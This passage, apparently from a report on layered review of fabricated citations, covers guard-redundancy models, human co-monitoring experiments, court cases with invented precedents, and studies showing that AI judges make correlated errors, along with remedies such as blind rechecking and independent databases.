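Sagan modeled the effect of guards relying on each other by assuming that one guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there were no public data on the size of this effect, and that a small change to the model gives a very different answer. In his version, each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

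| Guards | Lose 15 percentage points each time | Lose 15% of current level each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn thought his version more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. He also noted that a larger force can cope better with one traitor, for example by never leaving a guard alone in a critical place. He recommended collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) provided support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but it can't show how strong they are in a real organisation.

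Experiments show that people sometimes leave the work to each other. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who monitored an automated system together each found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well individually as people working alone, and the team found more. A court or journal could therefore get more from a second reviewer by recording what each reviewer finds and telling each one what they missed.

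### Why layers miss the same thing

Layers of review can miss the same fabrication because they all read the same text. In *Payne*, the defence lawyer and the trial judge both had the prosecutor's draft. At Wirecard, false balance documents could mislead anyone who relied on the audit file.

Reviewers who use the same tool can also make the same mistake. If Google Scholar lists an invented paper, two journals that search it can both accept the paper as real, even if their staff never speak.

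Reviewers may also defer to the level below. The appeal tribunal in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* repeated the precedents the lower tribunal had cited, apparently without looking them up. The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case supported closing a phase of the work without having read the reports. Hiding the earlier decision from a reviewer can reduce deference, but it won't expose a forged bank letter if the reviewer still sees only the letter.

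### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

A journal can run several AI checkers cheaply, but their agreement isn't proof, because they can make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested this with AI judges that had to pick the better of two responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

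The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges who would provide the same amount of statistical information is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three judges, this is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Ten smaller models with downloadable weights had less correlated errors but still provided only as much information as about 3.5 independent judges. (The ten were really five models, each used with two styles of prompt.)

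Adding five of the smaller judges to six leading ones made the group more varied, raising the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. If any one checker can raise a flag, the weaker models might catch some extra fabrications, but they would probably also raise many false alarms.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges often marked a wrong answer as correct because they had made the same mistake themselves, especially when the answer came from the same company's model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the two also tended to get the same cases wrong. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human graders also disagreed about some cases.

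None of these studies tested citation checking. An AI checker that looks up every source should depend less on the model's training data, but several such checkers could still rely on the same faulty database.

### Ways to restore independence

In the blind-spot example, adding a fourth layer of the same kind lowers the escape rate only from 40.3% to 40.0%. Adding a different check that catches half of the remaining fabrications, including those in the blind spot, lowers it to about 20%.

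| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different database | Same tool | For single checkers, but apparently not as a second layer |
| Different kind of checker | Same tool, and sometimes same text | Partly, with mixed results for AI judges |
| Blind rechecking | Deference | Yes, in laboratory searches and mammography |
| Party with an interest in objecting | Deference | No, there are only individual court cases |
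| Full check at the start | Same text and deference | In use at EMNLP 2026, but with no published test of its effect |

Checking references against a second database mostly helps by confirming genuine ones that the first database lacks. It catches an extra fabrication only if the first database listed the fake reference and the second doesn't, which is most likely if the second holds publishers' or courts' own records.

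The best practical evidence for using a different kind of checker comes from ACL, whose final check caught over 100 affected papers that peer review had passed. A lookup program and a subject expert work particularly well together, because the program can flag sources that don't exist and the expert can notice real ones that don't support the claim.

Blind rechecking means the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's findings. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for the letter E. People working alone found 39.8% of the letters. Pairs who worked blind found 70.9% between them, slightly more than the about 64% expected from two independent searchers. They also raised about twice as many false alarms.

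In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see marks that they believed their partner had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. But when the marks stopped appearing near the end, the pairs still found 67% of the letters, almost as many as the blind pairs, so neither method was clearly better. An earlier mammography study that Cymek describes found that blind reading had a marginal advantage but produced slightly more false alarms.

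How a reviewing body combines results also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes experiments in which averaging the judgements of two people who had searched separately raised detection of rare targets and reduced false alarms. Cymek counted an item as flagged if either person flagged it, which catches more but also includes both people's false alarms.

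These results may overstate how well extra review catches fabricated citations. In Cymek's first experiment, each hidden letter was found by several people, so none was impossible to spot. Two law clerks who separately read a brief without looking up its cases could easily both miss the same invented case.

A party with an interest in objecting has less reason to defer to the earlier decision. Losing parties exposed the fake cases in *Shahid* and *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, but Payne's lawyer did not object to the proposed order. A researcher could test how much the incentive matters by giving opposing lawyers and neutral clerks the same briefs, with planted fakes, and the same amount of time to check them.

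Checking every reference at the start depends least on later layers of review. If that check finds 95% of fabrications, 5% escape, compared with 12.5% for three independent layers that each find half. But reviewers who know about the check may pay even less attention to the bibliography, and authors can still add references afterwards. To find out how much still gets through, a conference could have people who haven't seen the original results recheck a random sample of accepted papers.
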